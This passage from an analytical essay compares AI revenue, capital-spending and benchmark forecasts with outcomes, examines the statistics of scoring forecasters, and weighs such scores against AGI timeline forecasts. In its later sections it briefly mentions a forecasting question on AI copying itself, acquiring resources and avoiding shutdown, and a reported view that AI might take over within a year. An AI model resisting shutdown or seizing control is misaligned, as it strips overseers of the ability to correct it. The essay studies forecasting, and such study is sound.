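A forecast that could be updated as news came in did much better. By August 2025, the estimate on Metaculus' question *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024) was $29.9 billion, within 2% of the outcome. Only 13 people had taken part, and they had seven more months of revenue reports than the AI Digest respondents. The August estimate doesn't count towards the question's spot score, which Metaculus set for December 9, 2024, five days after the question opened.

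Even Anthropic's own projection of its 2025 revenue was too low. Palazzolo and Efrati, in *It's Time to Take Anthropic and OpenAI's Wild Revenue Projections Seriously*, report that the company's "base case" was $2 billion. Its annualised revenue was about $1 billion at the start of the year, passed $4 billion around the middle and reached $9 billion by the end. If revenue grew smoothly between those points, Anthropic took in about $4 billion over the year, twice its base case. A base case is usually cautious, so the company may have expected more.

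### Revenue in 2026

LEAP's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. According to Todd, the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Their annualised revenue in August was $105 billion, up from $30 billion at the start of the year, according to You and Bye.

Cotra's median for December 2026 was $110 billion, including xAI. That will almost certainly be too low, but the outcome could easily fall between Cotra's 20th percentile of $60 billion and 80th percentile of $300 billion. Early in the year, a reader asked Kokotajlo and colleagues, who wrote *AI 2027*, for a forecast, and they replied that they had no confident answer.

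Todd's median of $225 billion is the only one of these forecasts that may prove too high. To reach it, revenue would have to keep doubling roughly every four months until December. Revenue grew about that fast between the end of March and the summer, but that was already slower than in the first quarter, when it nearly doubled in three months. If growth slows to its 2024 rate, when revenue tripled over the year, revenue will end 2026 at around $160 billion. Todd's forecast would then be too high by a factor of 1.4, a smaller error than the AI Digest median's.

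Extending Anthropic's trend would also have given too low a figure. Its revenue had been growing tenfold each year, and at that rate it would have risen from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to about $35 billion by the end of July 2026. The reported figure was $65 billion. Epoch AI had found weak evidence that after July 2025 growth had slowed to sevenfold a year. At that slower rate Anthropic would have overtaken OpenAI in December 2026, but it was well ahead by the summer. Traders on Manifold's *Will Anthropic's revenue run rate overtake OpenAI's in 2026* put the chance at 45% at one point after Anthropic reached $14 billion in February, though they had very little money at stake.

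*AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would have annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, about 40% less than Anthropic's actual figure. The prediction was closer to the revenue of OpenAI, which led the industry when the scenario came out and had reached a little over $40 billion a year by August. Anthropic's way of counting sales through cloud platforms explains some of the gap between its revenue and the forecast.

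Aschenbrenner's forecast that major technology companies would reach $100 billion a year in AI revenue by mid-2026 is harder to settle. You and Bye cite an estimate of $175 billion in annualised revenue for the whole generative AI industry in June. But OpenAI and Anthropic earned much of that, and it is unclear from the wording in the AI Prophecy Index whether they count as major technology companies.

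### Why forecasters who did well on benchmarks missed the money

Errors on benchmarks look smaller than errors on revenue partly because benchmark scores can't exceed 100%. When scores are converted to odds, the AI Digest median was too low by a factor of 1.8 on OSWorld and 2.8 on Cybench, and it was off by a factor of 1.9 on revenue. Still, the respondents were nearly exact on two other benchmarks, and their ranges for revenue were less reliable than those for any benchmark.

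Forecasters also had a good reason to expect slower revenue growth. You and Bye point out that technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely double it in a year. Someone who knew this would have expected growth at OpenAI and Anthropic to slow as the companies got larger, just as Wall Street expected growth in capital spending to slow. People forecasting scores on new benchmarks have no comparable history that would lead them to lower their forecasts.

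Some forecasters overestimated AI capabilities but still underestimated revenue. The AI Digest respondents did so, with forecasts that were too high on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs. Cotra's forecasts were too optimistic on most benchmarks and far too low on revenue. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures but underestimated the largest company's revenue. These forecasters seem to have misjudged how much customers would pay for a given level of ability.

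That relationship can change suddenly. OpenAI earned about $28 million in 2022, and its annualised revenue reached $1 billion the next year, after it released ChatGPT. You and Bye suggest that coding agents crossed a similar threshold around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. A forecaster could have predicted that model's test scores perfectly without knowing they were high enough for companies to start paying for agents on a large scale. If You and Bye are right, revenue growth may soon slow again until models cross another threshold.

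Poor data made the forecasts worse. Benchmark scores are usually public within days, but outsiders learn revenue figures from leaks and occasional announcements, often months late. The AI Digest organisers had this problem when they chose their starting figure.

### The forecasts compared

As with the compute forecasts, a ratio above 1 means the forecast was too low. For forecasts of 2026 capital spending, the ratio uses the companies' October guidance as the outcome.

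| Source | Forecast date | Forecast | Outcome | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Capital spending** | | | | |
| Wall Street consensus | Start of 2024 | About $186 billion | $251 billion | 1.3 |
| Wall Street consensus | Start of 2025 | About $301 billion | $416 billion | 1.4 |
| Wall Street consensus | January 2026 | About $540 billion | $720–740 billion | 1.3–1.4 |
| Wall Street consensus, after companies' guidance | Early 2026 | $667 billion | $720–740 billion | 1.1 |
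| Amazon, Google and Meta guidance | February 2025 | $240–245 billion | $298 billion | 1.2 |
| Amazon, Google and Meta guidance | Early 2026 | $490–520 billion | $550–570 billion | 1.1 |
| Baseline: same growth as the year before | Start of 2024 | About $149 billion | $241 billion | 1.6 |
| Baseline: same growth as the year before | Start of 2025 | About $407 billion | $416 billion | 1.0 |
| Baseline: same growth as the year before | Start of 2026 | About $690 billion | $720–740 billion | 1.0–1.1 |
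| **Revenue** | | | | |
| Anthropic's base case | About the start of 2025 | $2 billion over 2025 | About $4 billion | About 2 |
| AI Digest median | November 2024 to January 2025 | $16 billion by end of 2025 | $30.4 billion | 1.9 |
| Cotra | December 2024 | $17 billion by end of 2025 | $30.4 billion | 1.8 |
| Metaculus | August 2025 | $29.9 billion by end of 2025 | $30.4 billion | 1.0 |
| *AI 2027*, largest company | April 2025 | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion | 1.7 |
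| LEAP superforecasters | Before July 2026 | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $105 billion by August | At least 1.2 |
| Cotra | January 2026 | $110 billion in December 2026 | Open | |
| Todd | Before October 2026 | $225 billion by end of 2026 | Open | |

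## How much the scores can prove

In many of the comparisons so far, the source that expected AI to advance faster did better. The XPT's experts did better than its superforecasters on AI, for example, and traders who expected a rapid rise on FrontierMath did better than LEAP's panel. Whether such results show who is good at forecasting AI depends on how many separate tests they contain and whether the same people would also have done well if AI had advanced slowly.

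### What four XPT questions are worth

A likelihood ratio is the probability one forecaster gave to something that happened, divided by the probability another gave it, and it shows how far to shift trust towards the first. By the Forecasting Research Institute's figures, the ratio on MMLU is 3.5 in favour of the XPT's experts. Someone who had trusted the superforecasters four times as much as the experts should now trust the superforecasters only about 1.1 times as much.

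If the questions were independent, each ratio would multiply the odds left by the one before.

| Question | Likelihood ratio | Odds in favour of the experts so far |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 2.3 | 2.3 to 1 |
| MMLU | 3.5 | 8 to 1 |
| QuALITY | 2.2 | 17 to 1 |
| Olympiad gold medal | 3.7 | 65 to 1 |

Odds of 65 to 1 would nearly settle the matter, but the questions weren't independent. Suppose that, after learning the MATH result, the experts would have raised their MMLU forecast to 70% and the superforecasters would have raised theirs to 60%. The MMLU result would then have added a ratio of only 1.2, because most of the surprise was already in the MATH result. If all four results reflect a single surprise, the fast improvement of language models, they count as about one question. The evidence for the experts is then nearer the average ratio of 2.8 to 1. (This is a geometric average, the fourth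 root of 65.)

Scores on different benchmarks rise together. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, studied 39 language models released from 2019 to 2025 and found an average correlation of 0.82 between pairs of benchmarks. On five benchmarks, including MATH and MMLU, a single underlying factor explained 90% of the variation in scores. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) puts the figure at 79% for a more recent set of leading models. Part of this pattern arises because newer models are better at everything. But the XPT's participants were trying to predict how much better newer models would be, so their errors on different benchmarks shared this cause.

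By a standard formula, n questions whose errors have a correlation of ρ carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent questions. With ρ at 0.82, four questions are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and the XPT's evidence comes to 3.3 to 1. A hundred benchmark questions with the same correlation would also be equivalent to only about 1.2.

This is a rough guide, because the correlation between models' scores isn't the same as the correlation between forecasters' errors. Scores on different benchmarks may also be becoming less correlated. Krakauer found that the average correlation between four benchmarks had dropped to 0.43 among models released since September 2024, although there were only four such models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes one way models differ, with Claude models strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics. Questions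 about recent models may therefore be somewhat more independent than the XPT's were.

Even 2.8 to 1 may overstate the evidence in the experts' favor. A likelihood ratio should compare the probabilities each group gave to the score that occurred, but the XPT's benchmark percentages are probably the chances of a score at least that high. If both groups' forecasts were bell curves of the same width, the ratios for the actual scores would be 1.8, 2.3 and 1.4 instead of 2.3, 3.5 and 2.2, and the average over all four questions would be about 2.1.

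### When a lean looks like skill

A source that always expects fast progress will score well whenever progress is fast, even if it can't tell which milestones are more likely to arrive. In the invented example below, three people forecast ten milestones in a fast period and ten more in a slow one. In each period, five of the ten milestones look easier than the others. The optimist gives every milestone an 80% chance, the sceptic gives every milestone 20%, and the sorter gives 70% to those that look easier and 30% to the rest. In the fast period, all five that look easier arrive, along with three of the others. In the slow period, only two arrive, both from the five that look easier.

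| Forecaster | Brier score, fast period | Brier score, slow period | Both periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| Sorter | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Sceptic | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.34 |

The optimist ranks first and the sceptic last if only the fast period is scored, and the order reverses if only the slow period is scored. The sorter doesn't come first in either period but has by far the best record overall.

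Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) reach a similar result with coin flips in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. A hidden flip determines whether all later flips favour heads or tails by two to one. Someone who always gives heads a two-thirds chance averages a log score of −0.64 if the later flips favour heads and −0.87 if they favour tails. Someone who always says 50% averages −0.69 either way and, over enough flips, will almost certainly lose to whoever guessed the hidden flip correctly. They warn that the top forecaster in a large field has probably made a lucky bet of this kind. In AI forecasting, the overall pace of progress plays the role of the hidden flip, and since 2022 progress has mostly been fast.

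Correctly predicting the order in which milestones arrive is the best evidence of skill, because speeding up the whole field leaves the order unchanged. The optimist and the sceptic make no prediction about order. Levermore's shuffle test of the 2016 survey, which checked the order, is therefore a better test of skill than the one that moved every date by the same factor.

Calibration helps only when it is measured over periods in which progress moved at different speeds. In the fast period, the optimist looks perfectly calibrated, because eight of the ten milestones given an 80% chance arrived, and the sorter looks too cautious. Over both periods, only half of the optimist's milestones arrived, while the sorter's 70% forecasts came true 70% of the time and the 30% forecasts 30% of the time.

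A period of slow AI progress would be the clearest test, but there hasn't been one since most of these sources began forecasting. The XPT's climate questions are a partial substitute. The experts made larger errors on those questions, as they would if they leaned towards predicting fast progress.

One result from the AI Digest survey is some evidence against the idea that a fast year simply rewarded optimism. Respondents who expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030 tended to make more aggressive benchmark forecasts than the rest, but Epoch AI found that they scored slightly worse, by a margin that chance could easily explain (p = 0.39). Expecting fast progress gives a forecaster an advantage only when progress is faster than other forecasters expect. Most respondents already expected very rapid gains in 2025, so there was little advantage in expecting even more.

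### Which questions get a score

The choice of questions can favour one side before anyone makes a forecast. Organisers tend to pick benchmarks that are new, hard and popular with AI companies. Scores on these benchmarks have plenty of room to rise, and the companies have reasons to raise them. Sceptics might have done better on a survey about household robots and hospital paperwork. Even a general test can be heavily skewed. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a count of 6,402 ForecastBench questions, half of which came from a single database of armed conflicts.

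When AI solves a famous problem, people look up who predicted it, but few write about a correct forecast that nothing would happen. Paleka and colleagues found a similar bias in question sets that researchers had generated from old news stories, because news mostly covers things that happened. A small language model from 2021, with no access to the news, could learn to answer over 80% of one set's yes-or-no questions correctly from their wording alone.

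The same problem arises when people pick out successful forecasters afterwards. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) shows that, unlike in most sports, the winner of a large forecasting contest often isn't one of the best forecasters. Dominus tested whether any of 527 entries on ForecastBench had beaten the market price. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters both seemed to have done so. But about 90 entries could plausibly have been level with the market, and luck alone would make about two of those look like winners. The two results still deserve some weight, because other people had singled out both entries before Dominus ran the test.

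Grading early can also make a good forecaster look worse than a poor one. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 milestones a 20% chance of arriving within five years, and 20 do arrive, four each year. A grader who checks after one year finds four successes and no failures, because no milestone can fail before its deadline. On those four, the forecaster's Brier score is 0.64, worse than the 0.25 of someone who said 50% to everything. After five years, when all 100 milestones have a result, the forecaster's score is 0.16 and the other person's is still 0.25.

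This affects the XPT example, whose Olympiad question asked for the year in which AI would win gold. Graders could settle that question in 2025 only because AI had won. Without it, the multiplied odds drop from 65 to 1 back to 17 to 1. The same problem affects Todd's review, which graded several forecasts before their deadlines.

Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set and 10% in another could only have resolved "yes" by the time of grading. They recommend using only questions that could have resolved either way by then.

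### Errors in the recorded outcomes

A benchmark's recorded result can be off by as much as the forecasts of it. When OpenAI announced o3, it reported a FrontierMath score of about 25% from its own test. The 40.7% that settled the AI Digest question came from Epoch AI, whose tests often give lower scores. Epoch AI's highest score for o3 was 18.7%. If the same gap in odds applied to the model that scored 40.7%, OpenAI's method would have given that model about 50%. Forecasts made after o3's announcement would then look about right or too low, instead of slightly too high.

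The RE-Bench result of 1.13 was close to the median forecast of 1.1, but it covered only five of the seven tasks. If the model had averaged 0.6 on the other two, its overall score would have been 0.98, and if it had averaged 1.5, the score would have been 1.24. The forecast would have been good in either case, but the match was this close partly by luck.

OSWorld's tasks changed in July, and about a tenth of them rely on live web data, so scores from different months aren't fully comparable. The final result was later corrected to 72.6%, which roughly doubled the crowd's error in log-odds.

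Errors of this size could easily change the order of two sources that are a few points apart, but they don't matter when a forecast is wrong by a wide margin. LEAP's forecasts for FrontierMath, for example, would be far too low under anyone's test.

A disputed verdict on a yes-or-no question affects scores most when someone gave the event a very low probability. If a stricter judge had not counted the unofficial Olympiad medals, the ratio of 3.7 in favour of the experts would have become 1.07 in favour of the superforecasters. In a simple model by Paleka and colleagues, if judges get 2% of verdicts wrong at random, a forecaster gets the best expected log score by never giving a probability below about 4%, however unlikely the event seems.

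### Forecasts from different dates

A forecast for 2025 made in 2022 shouldn't be ranked with one made in 2025, and even a few days make a difference. On 3,175 ForecastBench questions, Dominus found that the market price's Brier score improved from 0.0843 to 0.0767 in ten days. That is nearly half of the superforecasters' lead over the market on the questions they answered. People forecasting AI can gain much more from waiting, as the AI Digest respondents who answered after o3's announcement did.

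MacKay (2025) concludes in *Who has the best probabilities?* that "there is no fair way to compare scores in different tournaments" when the events differ. Comparing each source with a trend line that uses only the data available on the day of the forecast partly solves this problem. An XPT participant who beat the 2022 trend and a specialist who beat the 2025 trend would both have shown some skill, but it would be hard to tell who had shown more.

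### What a fair test would need

In a fair test, every source would answer the same questions on the same day, with the same deadlines and the same background figures. The questions would cover many subjects, including some where progress is likely to be slow, and the organisers would repeat the test over several separate periods.

Metaculus' FutureEval contests between professionals and bots come fairly close, but they can't reliably detect moderate differences. At the end of 2024, the professionals led by 8.9 points per question, which is about the same as giving the right answer a 60% probability instead of 55%. Wilson doesn't list that round among the statistically significant wins.

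According to MacKay, if two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by δ, the gap between their average Brier scores over N independent questions has a standard deviation from luck of at most δ/√N. A forecaster who gives the true probabilities should beat one who is always ten percentage points off by an average of 0.1², or 0.01. Over 100 questions, the standard deviation can be as large as 0.1/√100, which is also 0.01, so the worse forecaster can still win about 16% of the time. Over 400 questions, this falls to about 2%.

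Showing that one forecaster is better than another takes more questions than the better forecaster needs to get the better score. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the usual 5% significance level, the expected gap must be about 2.8 standard deviations from zero. That requires (2.8 × 0.1/0.01)², or about 780, independent questions for the forecaster who is ten points off, and about 200 for the one who is twenty points off.

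Simulations give similar results. In Metaculus' *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world*, 100 independent questions were enough to detect a fairly large difference in skill less than half the time. *Wisdom of the crowds forecasting the 2018 FIFA Men's World Cup* (2020) simulated replays of a contest in which 57 people forecast 64 football matches. If the winner's probabilities had all been exactly right, that person would still have won only 28% of the replays, and would have needed about 576 matches for a 95% chance of winning. Small advantages are even harder to detect. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a contest for AI forecasters, would need between 2,200 and 15,500 predictions to confirm the slight edges over market prices that its designers simulated.

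By comparison, the XPT has 38 resolved questions on all subjects, and Metaculus' 2023 review covered 152 on AI. AI could help write and resolve more questions. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that produced 1,499 questions, and expert forecasters accepted about three-quarters of the sample they checked. However, few human panelists would answer that many questions.

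Asking more questions about AI would do little to show which sources are good at predicting the overall pace of progress, because a hundred closely related benchmarks over the same few years provide little more evidence than one. Graders would need results from several periods, including at least one in which AI advanced slowly. More questions would help show which sources are good at predicting the order of milestones, because a surprise that speeds up the whole field affects every milestone and so largely cancels out when graders look only at which came first. With several hundred varied milestones, graders could identify those sources within a few years.

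## Whether short-range accuracy should set the weights for AGI dates

A contest with several hundred varied questions could show who is good at forecasting AI a year or two ahead. But AGI may be decades away, so anyone who uses such a result to choose between AGI dates is assuming that this skill carries over to longer ranges.

The argument for weighting AGI dates by short-range accuracy is that people who forecast AI accurately probably understand what drives its progress, and that this understanding should also help them judge when AGI will arrive.

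Accuracy is only weak evidence of understanding, because a source that always expects fast progress scores well when progress is fast. Someone can also forecast well for years by extending a trend without knowing why it holds. This method works until the trend changes, and much of the disagreement about AGI is over whether it will. Even understanding next year's benchmarks may not help with predicting a date in the 2040s.

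### Current AGI dates

The published dates differ widely, partly because they refer to different events. The Metaculus figures below come from *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's date comes from *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Source | When asked | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | A lab would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
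| Dwarkesh Patel | November 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Metaculus | February 2026 | AGI, defined by four conditions | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
| LEAP superforecasters | Spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Median 2047 |
| LEAP experts | Spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Median 2050 |
| ESPAI researchers | 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 50% by 2047 |
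| ESPAI researchers | 2023 | Every occupation is fully automatable | 50% by 2116 |

LEAP's AGI dates are later than they look because the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the year on the assumption that the panel would agree before 2100. The median expert gave that agreement an 80% chance. Combined with the median year, this implies a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, rising to 50% only in the late 2050s.

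### Whether accurate forecasters hold different long-range views

The Forecasting Research Institute used the XPT to test whether short-range accuracy was related to long-range views, though the views were about risk rather than AGI dates. It compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various long-term risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant, so knowing how accurate someone had been up to 2025 was almost no help in predicting their risk estimates.

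Forecasting skill and views on risk could still be linked, because a score based on 38 questions is partly luck. If luck explains 90% of the variation in people's scores, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as about 0.13 (0.4 × √0.1). The questions also covered carbon capture and nuclear weapons, so the scores don't measure skill at forecasting AI alone.

Views on risk are also a poor substitute for AGI dates. In a later study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Yet the two groups gave similar chances that AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger,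 the institute's research director, reports 88% for the concerned group and 90% for the sceptics.

The XPT's organisers had a second way to judge long-range forecasters without waiting for the outcome. They asked participants to predict one another's forecasts, hoping to reward those who understood opposing arguments. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* reports that the fifth of superforecasters who did this best put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, while the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. These differences may arise because people tend to assume that others think as they do. Someone with an ordinary opinion will then guess the group's answer more accurately than someone with an extreme one, regardless of who is right about extinction.

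The AI Digest survey seems to provide the only published test of whether forecasters' short-range accuracy is related to their AGI dates. Epoch AI split the respondents by when they expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Those who said 2030 or earlier averaged a benchmark score of −0.014, and those who said later averaged +0.059, where higher is better. Individual scores ran from about −6 to 2, so the gap is tiny, and chance could easily have produced it (p = 0.39).

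This is evidence against the idea that people who forecast benchmarks well tend to expect AGI earlier, or later, than others do. But the test covers only one year and five benchmarks whose scores tend to rise together. It also included few people with late dates. Since 90% of respondents expected AGI by 2040, the test mostly compares people who expected it within about five years with people who expected it within about fifteen. It provides little evidence about how someone who expects AGI in 2060 would have scored.

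### Accuracy over longer periods

Technology forecasts are generally less accurate over longer periods. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) cites research by Fye and colleagues in which 38–39% of forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of longer ones. Other long-range predictions have done much better, including one set in which 13 of 18 were right. Hit rates also depend on how bold the predictions were.

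They also can't show whether the best short-range forecasters remain the best at long range. All forecasters could become less accurate while their ranking stayed the same, or the ranking could become a matter of luck. A 2020 research agenda, also called *Forecasting AI Progress*, proposed studying whether people who are well calibrated over a few years are also well calibrated beyond five. The XPT will provide some evidence when its next questions resolve in 2030, eight years after participants answered them. Eight years is still much shorter than the wait implied by LEAP's median of 2050.

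A forecast's accuracy may depend as much on its subject as on how far ahead it looks. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. Kokotajlo was mostly right about technical developments, including the move from chatbots to agents and the size of the largest training run in 2024. But his political and cultural forecasts mostly failed, including those of a surge in AI propaganda and an internet divided into ideological camps.

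Nardo argues that politics, the economy and culture will increasingly determine what happens with AI, and that nobody can forecast them by extending a line on a graph. These factors also affect when AGI arrives. The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down much, and the group's record on benchmarks doesn't show how well it can predict whether governments will intervene.

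### What benchmark scores mean for AGI

Two people can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still differ by decades on when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize. At the time, Lifland's median date for AGI was around 2031, while Erdil had publicly argued that it was several decades away. According to Epoch AI, a crucial difference between them is how closely they think benchmarks track progress towards human-level AI. Perfect forecasts of benchmark scores from both men would not have settled that disagreement.

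The AI Futures Project has met this problem in its own work. Its original model predicted when AI could replace a lab's software engineers by extending METR's time horizon until it reached a chosen length. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that they don't know what length would be enough, or whether any length would. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that in the spring he had cut his required length from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. No scored forecast can show whether that was a good judgement.

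The table shows roughly how much the requirement matters. It starts from METR's May 2026 result of 3.1 hours at an 80% success rate and assumes 2,000 working hours in a year. Kokotajlo estimated a doubling time of four months, and LEAP's spring forecasts implied about seven.

| Length of task that AI must complete | Horizon doubles every 4 months | Horizon doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 working year | Mid-2029 | Late 2031 |
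| 3 working years | End of 2029 | Autumn 2032 |
| 100 working years | Autumn 2031 | Autumn 2035 |

Requiring a time horizon a hundred times longer delays the AGI date by only two to four years, so a disagreement of several decades must have another cause. Someone who expects AGI in the 2050s may think that the trend will slow sharply, or that a model could complete enormous software projects and still lack something that most jobs need. Next year's time horizons will provide little evidence about either belief.

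AI revenue is a better test of whether benchmark gains turn into useful work. Patel wrote that AI was becoming impressive as quickly as people with early AGI dates expected, but useful only as quickly as people with late dates expected. Epoch AI thought the AI Digest results largely supported his view, except that revenue had grown to almost twice the median forecast. Customers evidently found AI more useful than even these unusually bullish respondents had expected.

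That is some evidence for Lifland's side, because it weakens the suspicion that high scores have little practical value. But it's far from decisive, since customers will pay a lot for a program that does one part of a job well, and revenue could keep growing for years without any system that can do the whole job.

The study of 22 people had little success finding short-range questions that would settle long-range disagreements. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the groups' estimates of AI risk began about 25 percentage points apart, and that the best question resolving by 2030 would narrow the gap by only about one point on average. One question was whether independent evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. A "yes" would have raised the sceptics' risk estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave "yes" only about a 1% chance, so they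 didn't expect the question to change their minds.

### How much the weights change the answer

On the XPT's question of whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, the AI experts gave 9% and the superforecasters 1%. With equal weights, the combined forecast is 5%. If the four resolved AI questions count as a single surprise, the experts get 2.8 times the superforecasters' weight, and the combined forecast is (2.8 × 9 + 1)/3.8, or about 7%. If the questions count as independent, the experts get 65 times the weight, and the combined forecast is about 9%.

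All of these weights apply only if accuracy in forecasting benchmarks carries over fully to forecasting AGI dates. Someone who thinks only half the evidence carries over could replace the 2.8-to-1 weight with its square root, about 1.7 to 1.

The choice of experts matters more than any of this. Hadshar (2023) points out in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that the 9% came from only five AI specialists. The median among all the tournament's experts who answered, including specialists in other risks, was 3%.

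| Weight of experts to superforecasters | Using the AI experts' 9% | Using all experts' 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 5% | 2% |
| 1.7 to 1 | 6% | 2.3% |
| 2.8 to 1 | 7% | 2.5% |
| 65 to 1 | 9% | 3% |

The averaging method also affects the combined forecast. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which gives extreme probabilities more influence. With equal weights, this combines 9% and 1% into 3%, while a simple average of the probabilities gives 5%.

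Wording changes the forecasts even more. The superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would say AGI existed by 2050. In a survey after the tournament, they gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or transform the economy as profoundly. On the same two questions, the AI experts gave 46% and 20%, though only five answered the first and 23 the second. The definitions differ, and people took less care over the survey, but forecasts this unstable don't justify fine adjustments to the weights.

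Any weighted average of the two groups' forecasts will fall between 1% and 9%, but Karger warns against assuming that the truth lies between them. In January 2023, the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030, far above that range, though it used a different definition and had seen ChatGPT. Samotsvety would have received a low weight based on its MATH benchmark forecast, which had been far too low.

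### The case for each way of weighting

Karger suggests that deferring to people at the frontier makes sense if AI is changing so fast that others can't keep up. The XPT's AI results are consistent with this, and they justify a mild preference for specialists on questions about AI capabilities. But specialists don't agree on a date. During the tournament, the spread of the AI experts' forecasts on the Bostrom question roughly tripled, while the superforecasters' spread shrank by 42%. There were only five experts, so one person could have caused most of the increase in their spread.

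Specialists also change their dates quickly. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo used their own record to calculate that, at 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the scenario's rapid takeoff to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected slower growth in computing and staff to delay it further, before allowing for any help from AI. Nine months later, Lifland and colleagues all expected AI that could replace a lab's researchers to arrive in 2027. A correction based on past pace is reliable only if the pace stays the same.

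Superforecasters may deserve more weight because they have the longest verified record, and it covers many subjects, including politics, which may decide when AGI arrives. Someone who is good at forecasting wars and elections could be more useful on a date in the 2040s than someone who is good at forecasting FrontierMath. However, Alexander calls AI an anomaly in which normally reliable methods seem to fail, and nobody has tested superforecasters over several decades. Those in the XPT may also have been more worried about AI than superforecasters in general, since Karger says that three others declined to take part because they thought the risks weren't real.

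Todd's rule for lab leaders' forecasts is that six months means 6 to 18, or one to three times as long as predicted. Applied to Jensen Huang's 2024 forecast that AI would do well on any human test within five years, the rule gives a date between 2029 and 2039. But the same evidence fits a fixed delay of up to a year, which would give 2029 or 2030. Forecasts of a few months can't show whether delays grow with the length of the forecast, and over five years that makes a difference of almost a decade. Some of the leaders' cautious predictions also came true early, so there's no good reason to stretch every date.

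**Weighting everyone equally** avoids reading too much into a few results, but it isn't neutral, because the average depends on how many groups of each kind someone includes, and groups that read the same research aren't independent. The sources in the first table also define AGI differently, so the average of their years wouldn't be the date of any particular event. Karger suggests instead checking whether a decision depends on which group is right. A government that would fund the same safety research whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050 doesn't need to choose a weight.

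### How forecasters changed their dates

If short-range misses were clearly informative about AGI, forecasters who had underestimated AI should have moved their AGI dates earlier. We can't yet tell whether LEAP's panelists did, because LEAP has no AGI dates from before spring 2026. LEAP did ask twice about AI's impact on society by 2040. The share of experts who thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century", comparable to electricity, rose from 38% in 2025 to 53% nine months later. Superforecasters' most common answer changed from a technology of the decade, like credit cards, to a technology of the century.

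Most individuals changed their answers much less than one might guess from these shares. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer on the ten-point scale. Of the rest, 15% moved up and 11% moved down. In the meantime, AI had done much better at programming and mathematics than the panel had predicted. Either many panelists didn't learn from those results, or they thought, as Erdil might, that the results had little to do with AI's effect on society.

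80,000 Hours reports that Metaculus's median forecast for AGI had fallen from 50 years away in 2020 to the early 2030s, but that over the year to February 2026 its 25% and 50% dates each moved two years later. By then, the AI Futures Project was moving its dates earlier. In the first three months of 2026, Kokotajlo's date for AI that could replace a lab's software engineers moved more than a year earlier.

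People's views can also change a lot after the forecasts they were scored on. Paul Christiano gave AI only an 8% chance of winning the Olympiad gold medal, and his record suffered when it won. By November 2026, according to Mowshowitz, Christiano thought that AI was on course for very rapid progress and might take over within 6 to 12 months. Giving him less weight because of the Olympiad forecast would now mean discounting one of the most urgent warnings about AI, even though his mistake was to underestimate it.
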